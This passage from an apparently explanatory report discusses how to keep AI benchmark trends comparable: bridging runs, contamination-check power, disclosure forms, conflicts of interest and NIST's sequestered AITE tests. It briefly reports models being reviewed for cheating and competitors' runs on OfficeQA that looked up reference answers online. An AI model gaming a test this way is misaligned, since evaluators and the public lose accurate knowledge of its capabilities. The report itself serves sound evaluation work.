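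Reruns take so much time and work that it would be unreasonable to require them for every old model on every new benchmark version. METR makes six runs per task, about 1,000 in total, and the process takes at least one to two weeks for each model. Much of that time goes into setting up the model, repairing broken infrastructure and reviewing runs for cheating.

A smaller bridging run is often enough to catch a large distortion. If a model solves about 75% of tasks, running it with both the old and new scaffolds on 100 random tasks gives the difference a standard error of roughly 4 points. An evaluator would notice a scaffold effect of 15 points but could easily miss one of 3. The report should give the standard error, since "we found no significant effect of the new scaffold" means little with so few tasks.

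Withdrawn models are a harder problem because nobody can rerun them. An evaluator that saved complete transcripts and final files can regrade old runs when the grader changes, and one that saved results for each task can drop faulty tasks from every model's score. Saved data doesn't help when the tasks or scaffold change. The evaluator then needs to have run the old model on the new version before the developer withdrew it, so a retirement date should prompt a last bridging run. If the evaluator missed that chance, the old series ends. Developers could also keep retired models available to evaluators for a while.

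Models with public weights avoid most of this. Moonshot AI offers the weights of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download on the model's page, so it can't take the model away from people who have a copy. But few outsiders can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so most depend on hosting companies, which may drop an old model or run it badly.

### What a negative check is worth

Another objection is that a clean result from a contamination check may reassure readers more than it should. How much reassurance it justifies depends on the check's power, which is the chance that it detects contamination when there is some. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) proposes audits calibrated by power. Its experiments use deliberately contaminated models, with power as the main outcome and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

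Suppose half of all models trained on a benchmark, and a check raises false alarms for 5% of the clean ones.

| Power of the check | Chance that a model with a negative result is contaminated |
|---|---|
| No check | 50% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% |

With a power of 30%, a negative result barely changes what a reader should believe. The objection is a good reason to report a check's power, or at least to admit that nobody has measured it, but a weak reason to report nothing, since that would leave readers with the 50%. The power can also differ between generations if one model reproduces text more readily than the other.

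Disclosure forms have a similar weakness, since answers may not be comparable between two companies, or even between two teams at one company. Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders use a fixed manual to code what published documents disclose about contamination. The median agreement between the coders was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 when one coder repeated the work. The coders often disagreed about whether an item applied at all. Angulo and colleagues have since added rules to settle such cases but haven't yet tested them.

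The same study found that only 13% of documents report an elicitation budget and that none addresses all five types of contamination. Current reporting omits so much that even an imperfect form would probably help.

### Task details and ignored footnotes

Publishing task details can contaminate the next generation of models. If an audit explains which hidden requirement makes a test unfair, models trained on the audit can learn how to pass that test. OpenAI disclosed one such requirement, the function name `get_annotation`, in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

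Evaluators can avoid most of the problem by publishing labels without explanations. A label such as "Task 214: overly strict test" lets anyone with the results recompute the scores without revealing anything about the solution. For private benchmarks, the maintainer can recompute the scores itself and publish the number of tasks affected. The maintainer also has to track where it sends the tasks during testing. When METR tests an open model, it looks for a host that retains no data, because its private tasks pass through the host's servers.

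The last objection is that readers ignore caveats, and they often do, as TNW did in its launch coverage of Astra. To make caveats easier to use, Reuel and colleagues built separate views of their evaluation records for researchers and for policy staff. These views help people who open the record, but not those who only see a number copied to social media.

A more reliable remedy is to put the like-for-like gain in the headline and the best-setup score in a footnote, so that people who copy only the headline number get the more accurate comparison. Developers have little incentive to do this when the best-setup score is more impressive, so journalists and forecasters will often have to make the switch themselves.

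### Who can check what

Only developers can search their unpublished training data. Benchmark maintainers know which tasks changed, and whoever ran a test has the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues conclude that the party publishing a score is in the best position to disclose contamination that occurred during the test.

These parties often have an interest in the result. On OfficeQA, a test of financial document analysis, Moonshot gave zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the reference answers online. Maier considers the rule reasonable but points out that Moonshot benefits from it. An outsider would need the transcripts of every model's runs, including Kimi's, to check whether Moonshot applied the rule evenly.

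Independent evaluation also costs money, and four model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI) helped pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs. The maintainers limit the risk of bias by keeping public records of how they judged and fixed each reported fault.

Outsiders can rerun public benchmarks, alter the tasks and probe for recall without anyone's permission, and they can do so quickly. Schaeffer and Räuker published their findings about K3.1 Pro's hidden rules on November 3, ten days after the launch. They could also compare the new model with its predecessor because both were available. Outsiders can't verify the training data or the scores on Kimi Code Bench, so claims based on an internal benchmark deserve less weight than claims based on a public one, unless an independent evaluator has run the internal benchmark.

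### Sequestered tests

A sequestered test keeps the tasks with a third party, which runs the models on them. NIST launched such a program, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task for it. Developers submit models, and NIST scores them on the same data with the same metrics. The public leaderboard is to show the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model.

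NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, each with a dataset marked version 1.0:

- controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that hold single electrons (641 trials);
- checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials);
- recognizing public safety events in images (3,000 trials).

The program started with results from a single example model released in fall 2025, so it can't show a trend yet. The number of trials is respectable, but three tasks are far too few to represent AI capability in general. According to NIST's *FAQs*, nobody should expect similar performance on new data and tasks, though many more datasets might make some generalization possible. Participation is also voluntary, so if developers submit only the models they expect to do well, the trend will reflect that selection.

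Keeping a test private addresses only one of the five types of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish, so NIST goes too far in describing unreleased data as a way to "remove the potential" for contamination. The provider of the dataset also keeps a copy. If the provider develops models, or works with a company that does, the test is not blind for those models. A trend report based on a private test should therefore name the owner of the data and anyone else with access to it.

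Repeated use of a test can inflate scores even if no task leaks. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally capable variants of a model to a 500-task test, and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.9 points. The best variant will score about 3.5 points above the average by luck. The effect is smaller if the variants fail the same tasks, but a developer that adjusts its model after each result will slowly fit it to the test. NIST partly guards against this by posting results for every submitted system with the organization's name, so readers can count each organization's attempts.

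NIST also plans to add harder tasks as models improve. This will create version breaks, as on any other benchmark, but NIST is well placed to link scores across versions. It holds both the data and the submitted models, so it could run old models on new tasks and keep running new models on version 1.0.
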